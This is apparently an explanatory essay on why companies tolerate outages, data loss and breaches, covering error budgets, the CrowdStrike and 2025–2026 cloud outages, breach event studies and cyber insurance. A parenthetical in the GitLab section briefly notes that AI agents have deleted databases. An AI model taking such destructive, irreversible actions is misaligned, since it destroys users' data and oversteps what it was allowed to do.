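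The 37% limit also depends on how security spending reduces risk. Later researchers extended it to many more functions relating spending to risk, but with weaker assumptions the best investment can be as high as the whole expected loss. A company also has to estimate *v* and *L* before it can use the formula, which is hardest for a rare and very large loss. Managers who are used to small breaches may estimate both numbers too low, and the formula will then produce a spending figure that is too low.

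Gordon and Loeb also showed that a company should not always put its money into its most vulnerable systems, since some of these may be too expensive to protect. So an outsider can't conclude that a company is complacent just because it leaves an obvious weakness unfixed.

### When the budget stops limiting anything

Suppose a service with a 99.9% target is down for 60 minutes every month. Under Google's policy, the team should spend much of its time unable to release anything new. If managers lower the target to 99.8%, the allowance rises to 86.4 minutes and the reports no longer show a problem, though customers still have the same 60 minutes of downtime. Lowering the target in this way is normalization of deviance. Keeping the target but approving an exception every month is closer to habituation.

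Lowering a target is sometimes right. Google tells teams to keep refining their targets, and it accepts a looser one where customers are satisfied despite missed targets. Distinguishing such a correction from drift would require evidence of customer satisfaction from before the change. Outsiders can seldom check, because companies rarely publish their internal targets.

The period over which a team counts failures also matters. Google Cloud (2018) points out that if the budget resets each calendar month, a team that exceeds it on day 1 can't release for the rest of the month, while a team that exceeds it on day 28 may not have to stop at all, because its next release falls in the new month. A rolling window avoids this, but older failures still drop out of the count. GitLab describes its own 28-day window as "enforcing a recency bias". Under a window of that length, a service that fails badly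 every six weeks will have a clean record for part of each cycle.

Averages can hide severe failures. Microsoft promises 99.9% uptime to business customers of Microsoft 365, its email and office software. It measures downtime in user minutes, multiplying the length of each incident by the number of users affected. In a company of 1,000 people, one employee could be locked out for an entire month and uptime could still be 99.9%.

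When Microsoft misses the target, it owes the customer a service credit, a discount on a later bill. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage credits* (2026), customers must request the credit, and the contract gives them nothing else for lost sales, overtime or missed deadlines. An office of 50 people who lose most of a working day can get up to $350. If each person costs the employer $30 an hour and gets nothing done for four hours, the office loses $6,000. The credit is therefore a weak incentive for Microsoft to prevent outages, though the risk of losing customers could be a stronger one.

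### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Early on 19 July 2024 (UTC), it sent its customers a small file describing suspicious activity to watch for. The file relied on 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software looked for the 21st, it read a part of memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker for such files had a bug and let this one through.

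The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

The mismatch had existed for months, but CrowdStrike sent out several files of the same type in March and April without trouble because none of them made real use of the 21st item. It later cited these successes as one reason it had trusted the July file. NASA's engineers had become confident in the same way after flights came back safely. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software itself in stages, but sent files like this one to everybody at once. Delta Air Lines, the worst-hit US airline, argues that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

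Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of this, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. These are early estimates from a model, and they omit losses to smaller companies and the public, so the total loss was higher.

CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% on the day and had lost more than a third of their value two weeks later, while the wider market was also falling. By late November 2024 they were above their price before the outage. The company kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers that autumn. Customers may not have been much bothered by the outage, may have found it too much trouble to switch, or may have believed CrowdStrike had fixed the problem. They had some reason to believe it was fixed, because CrowdStrike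 began releasing these files in stages, added a check for the mismatch that led to the outage, and gave customers control over when they received updates. With these changes, CrowdStrike went further than absorbing the losses and altered the process that had led to the failure.

CrowdStrike has done well in court so far. The company announced that in June 2025 a federal court dismissed a class action by airline passengers because federal law bars such state-law claims (CrowdStrike, 2025). SecurityWeek reported that a judge also dismissed a suit by shareholders, who had failed to prove that the company intentionally defrauded them.

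Delta has made the largest known claim. It cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its costs at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. On 16 May 2025 a Georgia judge let it try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. News outlets disagreed about who had won. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that Delta can pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasizes that the judge dismissed claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices. The gross negligence claim matters most because proving it could let Delta recover more than the limit on damages in its contract. 2LT reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta either to lose or to get a few million dollars. Delta's suit was still unresolved when the shareholders'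 suit ended.

Delta's own part in the damage is also disputed. Delta took five days to recover, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old systems and its refusal of help. Passengers are also suing Delta, and in January 2026 a federal judge let them pursue some claims that the court had previously dismissed (Caulder 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). The US government has closed its investigation of Delta (iTnews, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

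Two years after the outage, companies were still arguing over who should pay. In July 2026 United sued one of its insurers, Homesite, over a $5 million share of its losses. United says its seven other insurers paid (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite has asked a court to rule that it owes nothing, and alleges that United is trying to recover the same loss twice (Romero, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, 2026).

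### Cloud outages in 2025 and 2026

Cloud providers rent computing power and storage to other companies, so one fault can stop thousands of businesses at once. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in Virginia. According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, the potential losses were as high as $581 million. Amazon switched these processes off worldwide until it could make them safe.

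Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, failed the following week. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that a faulty configuration change spread because a bug had disabled the safeguard that should have blocked it. Microsoft had another outage on 9 December, which it attributed to a change in how it balanced traffic, and a similar one six weeks later. The Stack blames buggy updates and overstretched infrastructure. Power failures at two sites in the western United States caused more problems, one in January and one in February 2026.

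On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365 went down around the world. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) cites Microsoft's preliminary report, which put the length of the email outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes. For a customer affected throughout, that is as much downtime as a 99.9% uptime target allows in about 33 months.

Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes how the outage happened. In July, Microsoft updated the servers that direct traffic to its services and introduced a bug that appeared only under certain heavy loads. Its load tests missed the bug because they used only older, weaker hardware, which was less prone to the problem. The update ran worldwide for more than three months "without impact". In November, a fault in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software, sent extra traffic to these servers while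 almost 14% of their capacity was out of service for another reason. Some servers froze. The system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, as designed, and these froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem stopped them from working.

*Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage* (Sellers, 2026) reports that sheriff's offices, courts, state agencies and hospitals lost their email. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects early estimates of the insured losses. The lowest came from CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, which thought the losses would probably be under $100 million. Most of the reported harm was inconvenience and lost working time, which insurance often doesn't cover.

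Providers usually fix the particular fault that caused an outage. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two outages in late 2025 after changes spread across its whole network at once. It promised to roll out such changes gradually. In February 2026, one of its cleanup programs treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, which cut off some customers for six hours. Cloudflare promised better testing, a redesigned way of undoing changes and closer monitoring for unusually widespread changes, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

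As with Optus, each outage had a different immediate cause, but Messageware, which sells email software, counts three outages in 2025 and 2026 in which a sound safety check failed because a bug elsewhere had corrupted the information it received. Microsoft publishes a preliminary review of an outage, completes an internal review, generally within 14 days, and then publishes a final version, according to its *Azure status history* (2026). Such a review is good at finding what broke, but it is less likely to explain why a company keeps having outages.

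It is hard to say whether customers would be better off paying for more reliability, because the cost figures are rough and often come from companies that sell monitoring tools. Splunk, for example, puts downtime at about $900,000 an hour, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026), while New Relic's figure for a serious outage is $1.85 million. It is clearer that a company can't budget for its provider's failures as if they affected no one else, because an airline, its bank and its customers fail together if they all use the same cloud. Euronews' *Delta-Panne* (2026) reports that by 23 November 2026 Delta had suffered another failure and the US intelligence chief was warning of more outages.

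### Lost data and untested backups

An error budget suits outages because a service works as well as before once it is restored. Data can be lost permanently, so the main protection is a backup.

GitLab believed it had several. On 31 January 2017, one of its engineers was trying to repair a backup database that had stopped keeping up with the main one. He meant to empty the backup database's files and start again, but ran the command on the main one. He stopped it within seconds, when about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes were left. (AI agents have since deleted databases too.)

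The staff then looked for a copy to restore. The daily backup had been failing because it used the wrong version of the database software, and the mail system had rejected the emails reporting the errors. GitLab had never turned on its cloud provider's disk copies for the database servers, and the backup database was already empty. The staff restored a copy that an engineer happened to have made for testing about six hours earlier. GitLab lost the changes customers had made since then, affecting about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but no code. In its public account, GitLab explained that nobody had been responsible for testing the backups.

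A broken backup and a working one look the same until someone tries to restore from them. If a backup has a 2% chance of silently breaking each month, and nobody tests it, the chance that it still works after three years is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. A near miss gives staff an event to interpret, correctly or not, but a backup that breaks silently gives them nothing to get used to and no reason to worry. A monthly trial restore would reveal the fault within a month.

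Several backups give less protection than they seem to if the same thing can break them all. Five independent backups, each with a 52% chance of being broken, would all be broken only about 4% of the time. At GitLab, the backups had different technical faults, but the faults all lasted because nobody was responsible for testing.

Backup power can fail in the same way. Haranas reports that when a cable fault cut the main supply to a Google data center in London in October 2026, an error in the controls delayed the return of power, and some services had problems for about six hours.

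The South Korean government had no backup of G-Drive, where about 125,000 civil servants stored their work, when fire broke out at its main data center on 26 September 2025. A battery caught fire at the center, the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, while workers were moving batteries away from the servers. The batteries were past their ten-year warranty. Hundreds of government systems went offline, some because the fire destroyed them and the rest because officials shut them down. Most had backups elsewhere, but the fire destroyed about 858 terabytes of files on G-Drive. The personnel ministry was especially affected because it had required its staff to keep all their work there. Officials recovered some documents from computers, emails and other government systems.

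The government said G-Drive was too large to back up. At ordinary commercial prices of roughly $20 per terabyte a month, a copy would have cost about $17,000 a month, although a secure government system would cost more. Going without a copy would count as deliberate tolerance if someone had compared this cost with the value of the files, but the government mentioned only the system's size in its explanation. The civil servants who had to store their work on G-Drive did not make the decision to go without a backup.

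## How investors and customers respond to breaches

Investors can sell their shares after a company has a data loss, outage or breach, and customers can leave. If enough of them did, a breach would cost the company much more than the repairs and the settlement, and its managers would have a stronger reason to prevent the next one. Researchers have tested whether investors and customers respond this way mainly by studying breaches, which usually have a clear announcement date.

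### How an event study works

A share price can fall on the day of a breach simply because the whole market fell. An event study allows for this by comparing the share's return around the announcement with the return expected without it. The difference is the abnormal return. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches*, calculate it as

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ)

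where *R* is the share's return that day, *R*ₘ is the market's return, and *α* and *β* describe how the share normally moves with the market. They estimated *α* and *β* from 92 trading days that ended shortly before each announcement.

Suppose a company's *α* is zero and its *β* is 1.2, meaning its shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day it announces a breach, the market falls 0.5%, so the shares' expected return is −0.6%. The shares actually fall 1.5%, which makes the abnormal return −0.9%. If the company was worth $20 billion, the breach appears to have cost its shareholders $180 million. The next day the market rises 1% and the shares rise 1.4% instead of the expected 1.2%, an abnormal return of +0.2%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −0.7%.

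One company's result proves little, because share prices also move for reasons nobody can identify. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, a fall of 0.9% is unremarkable. Averaging over 100 breaches reduces the standard error to 0.2 points, small enough to detect such a fall. But random movements accumulate over a year of 250 trading days, raising the standard error of the same average to about 3.2 points. Event studies are therefore much better at measuring the first few days after a breach than the first year.

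### How much share prices fall

Acquisti and colleagues studied 79 breaches between 2000 and early 2006. The average abnormal return was −0.41% on the day of the announcement and −0.58% by the end of the next day. After that the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Russell Lange and Eric Burger compared the stock prices of companies that had suffered breaches with those of others in the same industries. The breached companies were 1.13% behind after three days but 0.05% ahead by day 14, according to *Security Breaches Don't Affect Stock Price* (Schneier, 2018). The number of records, the sensitivity of the data and the other details that Lange and Burger tested explained no more than about 16% of the variation between companies. Schneier, a security expert, concluded that the market would not fix the problem and that governments would have to regulate.

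Islam and Walter's *Are Shareholders Indifferent To Data Breaches* describes a study of 92 large breaches at listed companies from 2015 to 2020. Most had little or no effect on the share price. The exceptions were breaches at companies such as Equifax and Capital One, which lost both financial and personal information central to their business.

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) also found that investors' response depended on whether attackers took financial information, in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*. Their 2018 working paper, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms*, covered attacks by outsiders from 2005 to 2017 and found an average abnormal return of −0.84% over three days. The average was −1.09% when attackers took financial information, which here includes social security numbers. There was no significant fall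 when they took only other personal data, such as medical records or email addresses.

These results are fairly typical. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites an analysis that combined 63 studies of security breaches and found an average fall of 0.953%. A breach can occasionally end in insolvency, though, as it did in one of the 45 European cases that Ford (2021) examined.

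The largest recent study, *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025), found a smaller effect. It used 776 news reports of attacks on US companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell 0.30% over three days, after allowing for market movements and the usual differences between types of company. The researchers multiplied this by the companies' average value, $206 billion, to get an average loss of $619 million.

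That dollar figure is probably much too high, because it assumes that large companies fall by the same percentage as small ones. In their own data, small companies fell 0.79% when a prominent news outlet reported the attack, and large ones fell only 0.06%. Acquisti and colleagues tried the same multiplication on their sample and got more than $140 million per breach. When they used each company's own abnormal return and market value instead, the average loss was about $10 million.

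Company size matters even more in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025), which covers 54 incidents that companies reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. From the day before the report to five trading days after it, shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%. Block did not subtract the overall market's movement, so these are not abnormal returns. The sample contains only incidents that companies reported as important to investors, which may be why the small companies' shares fell so far.

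Studies agree less about the following year. Ervine (2026), in *Cyber Incidents*, reports a study by ISS STOXX and ISS-Corporate of US companies that disclosed significant incidents from 2022 to 2024. Their shares were still 4.9% behind the market after 250 trading days, and the gap was larger in finance and health care. The 2025 paper on DeFi crime cites a comparison of matched companies in which the affected ones fell 15% to 18% behind within 12 months. But Lange and Burger followed companies for six months and found no lasting gap.

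The breaches may have caused the long-run losses. But a company with weak security may also be badly run in other ways, and its shares might have done poorly without a breach. In a small sample, random share price movements over a year can also produce a gap of several percent.

### Are investors numb?

In 2006, Acquisti and colleagues were already asking whether "privacy fatigue" was setting in. They found no change over time in the market's reaction to breaches, but most of the breaches they studied happened within a period of about a year, so they could not have seen a slow decline.

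Charoen and Khern-am-nuai (2024), in *Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures*, found that share prices reacted significantly less to breaches at S&P 500 companies from 2013 to 2021 than earlier studies had reported. They attribute this to a change in how consumers see breaches. But S&P 500 companies are large, and large companies' shares react less anyway, so a different mix of companies could explain some of the decline.

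It is better to compare years within one dataset. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found more negative reactions during the dot-com boom than after it, although breaches had no significant effect overall. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found the opposite trend in later years. They divided their sample at June 2015, when the US government's Office of Personnel Management announced a breach that exposed 22.1 million records. The average three-day fall was 0.01% before that date and 0.33% after it. The shock of the 2015 breach may have revived a response that habituation had weakened. But only 81 of the 776 reports came from the earlier period, so the contrast is weak evidence.

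Even if investors' reaction did shrink, they might have good reasons. Most breaches may cost the company very little, or the share price may already reflect the risk. Numbness and these two explanations predict different price movements. If investors are numb, they would ignore costs that later appear in the company's accounts, and the share price would then fall slowly. If the costs are usually small, the price should fall mainly when a breach threatens sales or brings large bills. If investors have already allowed for the risk, the price should fall most when the breach is a surprise.

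Investors react to the theft of card numbers but ignore the theft of email addresses, which is evidence that they have not become numb to breaches in general. Kamiya and colleagues also found that when attackers took financial data, shareholders lost much more than the company's direct costs, and that this extra loss was greater where sales growth suffered more. Investors seem to have been estimating how much business the company would lose. If so, they react little to other breaches because those breaches do the company little damage.

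There is also some evidence that share prices already include the risk of a breach. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that after a breach, shares in companies with strong data-privacy policies fell about 1.5 percentage points further than shares in other companies. Investors would be less likely to expect a breach at a company with strong policies, so its share price would have included less of the risk.

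They also found that shares fell 0.79% after a company's first attack and only 0.14% after later ones, which was not significantly different from zero. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes earlier research in which an attack set off a wave of selling only if it was the company's first. Investors may have learned from the first attack that the company was vulnerable and lowered the price then, or they may equally have got used to attacks on that company. The difference between first and later attacks is only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and hackers may attack large companies more often.

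By contrast, Kamiya and colleagues (2018) found weak evidence that a second attack within a year hurt the share price much more than other attacks did. Investors may expect any large company to be attacked occasionally, but may see two attacks in quick succession as a sign that its managers failed to fix the problem.

Comparing the fall in share price after a repeat breach with the breach's eventual cost would help test these explanations. If investors were numb, the cost would exceed the fall. A slow decline like the one Ervine reports would support numbness if it held up in larger samples. For now, the best-supported explanation for most of the weak reactions is that the breaches cost the company little.

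A share price reflects what shareholders expect to lose, so its response to a breach doesn't measure the harm to customers. Even perfectly attentive investors would ignore a customer's stolen identity unless the company had to pay for it. Acquisti and colleagues call harm that the company doesn't pay for a negative externality, and Islam and Walter compare it to pollution.

### What customers do after a breach

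Customers can make a company share their losses from a breach by leaving, and many say they would. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali cite a survey by Vercara, a security company, in which 75% of US consumers said they would stop buying from a brand that had suffered a cyber incident. But in a national survey by the research organization RAND, *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon and colleagues, 2016), only 11% of those who had received a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the company.

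Sales figures are better evidence than surveys of how customers respond to breaches. In *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, Molitor studied a hotel company's breach that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. Molitor suggests that customers may pay limited attention to privacy.

Kamiya and colleagues found a longer effect when attackers took financial data. Sales growth was lower for three years, with significant declines at large companies and retailers. Shoppers can usually switch stores more easily than banks, so retailers may have more to lose. Target, a US retailer, lost the data of almost 70 million customers in late 2013, and its operating profit fell 28.6% over the next four quarters. Its Canadian business was also losing money, so the breach was not the only cause.

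A breach can make a company better known. FDD's *Any Publicity Is Good Publicity* (2020) looked at 43 companies and found that a measure of brand power and familiarity rose by 13% to 22% after a breach of average size. After 11 of the largest breaches, it fell by 14% to 18%. But people can become more familiar with a company by reading bad news about it, so the rise doesn't show that they trusted it more.

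Customers who stay can still protect themselves by changing their passwords, but often don't. In *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?* (2020), Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia used records of the passwords that 249 people typed. Of the 63 who had accounts at breached sites, a third changed their password there, and only 13% did so within three months of the announcement.

People can also freeze their credit, which stops most lenders from seeing their credit file and makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their name. For *"I've Got Nothing to Lose"* (2018), Zou and colleagues interviewed 24 consumers after the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau. Many were worried, but few had found out whether the breach affected them, and even fewer had done anything to protect themselves. Their reasons included the cost of protection, a belief that thieves would not choose them, and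 a tendency to wait until something bad happened. Freezes cost money in many states until Congress made them free in 2018.

"Breach fatigue" is the claim that people stop responding to breach notices because they have received too many. The low rates of action fit this claim, but they would also fit if people had never responded much. To show fatigue, researchers would need to find that the same people do less after their fifth notice than after their first, when the exposed data is equally sensitive. The interviews suggest that the effort and expense of acting would put many people off even the first time. Some may also reason that thieves already have their social security number, so another leak makes little difference.

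### T-Mobile and Equifax

T-Mobile confirmed the first of its recent large breaches in August 2021. The attacker had taken data on current, former and prospective customers, including many Social Security numbers. In July 2022 the company agreed to settle the class actions and promised to spend another $150 million on security by the end of 2023.

Four months later, in November 2022, another attacker began to collect customer data through a badly configured connection to T-Mobile's systems. By the time the company noticed in January 2023, the attacker had information on about 37 million accounts. The data included names, addresses and dates of birth, but no social security numbers or card details. T-Mobile had another, much smaller breach early that year.

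T-Mobile's breaches did not drive away customers in large numbers. The company grew from about 102 million customers at the end of 2020 to nearly 120 million at the end of 2023. The share of its monthly-billed phone customers who left each month fell from 0.98% in 2021 to 0.87% in 2023. T-Mobile was also improving its network and absorbing the customers of Sprint, a rival it had bought in 2020, so it might have grown even faster without the breaches.

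Fatigue may be one reason customers stayed with T-Mobile. Another may be that leaving would not have made them much safer, since T-Mobile could not take back the stolen data and its rivals had breaches too. In 2024, AT&T disclosed a breach that affected about 73 million current and former account holders.

The $350 million settlement was about $4.57 for each of the 76.6 million people affected and less than two days of T-Mobile's 2021 revenue, so the company could easily absorb it. Its 2024 settlement with the Federal Communications Commission required more specific changes. T-Mobile had to divide its network into sections so that an intruder could not move freely between them, introduce phishing-resistant logins, and have its security chief report regularly to the board.

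T-Mobile's security may have improved. When Chinese state hackers broke into several US phone companies in 2024, T-Mobile said it had stopped them before they reached sensitive customer data. This is the company's own account, and one successful defense is not much evidence. If security did improve, lawsuits and regulators probably contributed more than customers, who had given the company little financial reason to change.

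Investors treated Equifax much more harshly. In September 2017 the credit bureau announced a breach that affected as many as 143 million people in the United States. SecureWorld's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* reports that Equifax lost roughly $5 billion in market value within days. Two months later, its share price was still almost a quarter below its pre-attack level, according to the 2018 paper by Kamiya and colleagues. Chief executive Richard Smith and other executives resigned.

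The breach cost Equifax more than $650 million in legal fees, security work and other expenses, according to Chen. In 2019 the company agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle claims by federal agencies and states. Even if these sums did not overlap, they would total much less than the initial fall in Equifax's market value. Investors had apparently expected the company to lose business as well, or to face much larger penalties.

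Equifax's revenue still rose slightly after its 2017 breach, from $3.36 billion in 2017 to $3.41 billion in 2018, and its share price returned to its pre-breach level after about two years. Equifax mainly sells information to lenders and other businesses. Most of the people in its files had never chosen to deal with it and had no way to leave.

The contrast with T-Mobile fits the study that Islam and Walter describe. Equifax's whole business depends on holding financial records, whereas T-Mobile sells phone service and holds personal data incidentally. Investors' anger did not make Equifax's settlement more generous. Even at its maximum of $700 million, which included government penalties, it came to less than $5 per person affected, about the same as T-Mobile's.

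## What insurance does to the incentive to prevent failures

Most breaches cost a company little, and insurance can make even an expensive one easy to tolerate. The company pays an insurer a regular premium, and the insurer pays most of any loss.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $10 million. Without insurance, it loses nothing in most years and $10 million about once a decade, which could bankrupt a small company. An insurer that covers 1,000 such companies can expect about 100 losses a year. If the failures are independent, it will usually see between 80 and 120. Its payments are steady enough that it can charge each company a similar amount every year.

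Insurance keeps companies in business and gives them money to compensate people they have harmed. But it also replaces losses that used to threaten the company with an ordinary annual premium. Because the insurer will pay for a failure, the company has less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard.

### A control that insurance makes unprofitable

Suppose the same company can buy a security control for $400,000 a year that halves the chance of the failure to 5%. Without insurance, the control reduces the company's expected loss from $1 million a year to $500,000. The company saves $500,000 by spending $400,000, so it should buy the control.

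Now suppose the company has insurance with a deductible of $1 million, the part of each loss it must pay itself. The insurer pays the other $9 million and charges the same premium whether or not the company has the control. The control now reduces the company's expected loss from $100,000 a year to $50,000. The company would be spending $400,000 to save $50,000, so it goes without the control, and the failure remains twice as likely as it would be with it.

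Most of the control's benefit would go to the insurer, whose expected payments would fall from $900,000 a year to $450,000. If the insurer lowered the premium by at least $350,000 for companies with the control, they would have no financial reason to refuse it, and the insurer would still keep up to $100,000 of its saving. Both could gain, but only if the insurer can check that the control exists and works. A higher deductible could also restore the incentive, but with a flat premium it would have to be at least $8 million, and the policy would then cover very little.

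The example assumes that the policy covers every kind of loss, but real policies don't. Insurance probably paid only a small part of the CrowdStrike losses. If the failure in the example also cost the company $7 million in lost sales that no policy covered, the control would again save it $400,000 and just pay for itself. Woods and Moore argue in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* that because insurers cover only some of the losses, security benefits the company more than the insurer, and a rational company would already have any control worth its price. Moral hazard should therefore be worst when a policy covers nearly everything the company itself would lose.

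### How insurers can raise standards

Insurers can counter moral hazard by requiring certain controls as a condition of cover, or by charging less to companies that have them. They can also raise the premium after a claim, send in specialists after an incident to limit the damage, or refuse to insure a company.

Methods like these have worked for other dangers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, gives fire as an example. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still adopt its model codes as law. US car insurers funded an institute, founded in 1959, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

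Raising the premium after a claim works best for small, frequent losses. In the example, the control would be worth buying only if a claim added at least $7 million to the company's later premiums, which would mean repaying most of the payout. An insurer also can't learn much from a clean record when failures are rare. The company has a 59% chance of going five years without a failure if it lacks the control and a 77% chance if it has it.

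Requiring a control works better for rare failures than offering a discount for it. If an insurer won't sell a policy without the control, the company has to weigh the $400,000 against having no insurance. But this works only if other insurers require the control too.

### What cyber insurers did

Cyber insurance grew out of lawsuits over breaches. In 2002 California passed the first US law that required companies to tell people when their data was stolen, and many of those people then sued. Insurers began to sell policies that paid the legal costs. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in 2012 to discuss how to make this market grow. The government hoped insurers would use their claims data to find out which security measures worked, and reward companies that adopted them, as fire insurers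 had done with sprinklers.

Woods and Moore looked for evidence that this had happened. They reviewed earlier studies and interviewed nine underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price, at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Insurers asked applicants about security, but often only in general terms, and some large clients answered by phone instead of filling in the form. In one study of the pricing formulas that insurers filed with US regulators, 45% did not include security. Discounts existed, but they were far smaller than the $350,000 reduction in the example, and most controls cost far more than they saved on the premium.

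Contracts rarely required basic security either. One insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System, alleging that it used default settings and outdated software despite describing its security differently in its application. It was the first case of its kind, and people in the industry commonly responded that the client should have negotiated such requirements out of the contract.

Woods and Moore put much of the blame for insurers' lax security requirements on competition. Brokers, who help companies choose a policy, tend to send them to whichever insurer asks the fewest questions. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more from broad cover than from a cheaper policy with strict conditions. An insurer that required more security would lose customers to one that did not. Insurers also had trouble knowing which security measures to require, because sellers of security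 products had not been able to show that their products reduced losses, as fire doors do.

This evidence, from 2019 or earlier, shows that insurers did little to raise standards. It doesn't show that companies became more careless after they bought insurance. To establish that, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without cover, because companies that choose to buy it may already be more worried about security.

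The cyber insurance market changed when criminals turned to ransomware, software that locks a company's data until it pays. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, which insurers had not expected, and they raised premiums steeply. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that for two decades the market had rewarded insurers for taking on risks they did not understand. Ransomware ended this and made room for insurers that could price the risk accurately and push customers towards better security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard practice.

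Schwarcz and Wolff gave a less favorable assessment in 2025. By then insurers were sending applicants long questionnaires and sometimes requiring multi-factor authentication, but they seldom tested the answers. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers still based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so the company in the example would effectively pay a flat premium. CSIS reports that Wolff's book on the history of cyber insurance also found that such insurance had largely failed to regulate security.

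These accounts are compatible if ransomware made insurers stricter about whom they would insure without making them much better at measuring security. Insurers became stricter only because of their own heavy losses. If those losses fall and insurers compete harder for customers, brokers can again look for the insurer that asks the fewest questions.

After a ransomware attack, paying the ransom may be the cheapest option for the victim and its insurer, but the payment also funds attacks on other companies. This externality is one reason Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may have helped finance the crime they were insuring against.

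### Why a paid claim teaches so little

Woods and Moore regard help after a breach as the success story of cyber insurance. An insurer that can supply experienced investigators within hours is very useful to a small company with no plan. But the way insurers organize this help tends to keep the investigators' findings secret.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people, mainly lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. A company that discovers a breach calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm usually runs. The law firm recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list and often hires them on the company's behalf.

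The main reason is confidentiality. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand a company's documents, including a report on what went wrong. Attorney-client privilege protects communications a lawyer needs to give legal advice, and a related rule protects material a lawyer or consultant prepares for a lawsuit. If a lawyer directs the investigation, the company can argue that these rules protect the findings.

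After a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a breach report, some lawyers decided it was safer not to have such reports written. About 75% of one lawyer's cases used to produce a written report, and now at most 25% do. An investigator said that fewer than 5% of cases end with a request for a formal report, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Another investigator described a long argument with a lawyer over whether a report could say that a server was vulnerable.

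Recommendations are especially risky to write down. If an investigator advises a company to replace a system, and the company has another breach before replacing it, the advice becomes evidence of negligence. McGregor attributed AI companies' reluctance to record harms to the same fear of lawsuits.

Insurers mostly go along with this. One of the largest US cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. Secrecy makes sense for any single claim, because the insurer may have to pay part of the damages if customers sue. Over thousands of claims, though, it keeps insurers from learning which controls prevent losses. A minority of the underwriters complained about this. The premium in the example is flat partly because an insurer can't reward a control if it never learns whether the control would have helped.

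A company may still learn from a breach without a written report. Most of the lawyers thought clients were as likely to follow spoken recommendations as written ones, though a sizable minority disagreed. Some investigators said security managers need a written report to get money from their executives. Woods and colleagues did not measure whether companies without reports had more breaches later, so the effect inside the company is uncertain. The loss to everyone else is clearer. Even a regulator described asking for reports only halfheartedly, because most of the time there are none.

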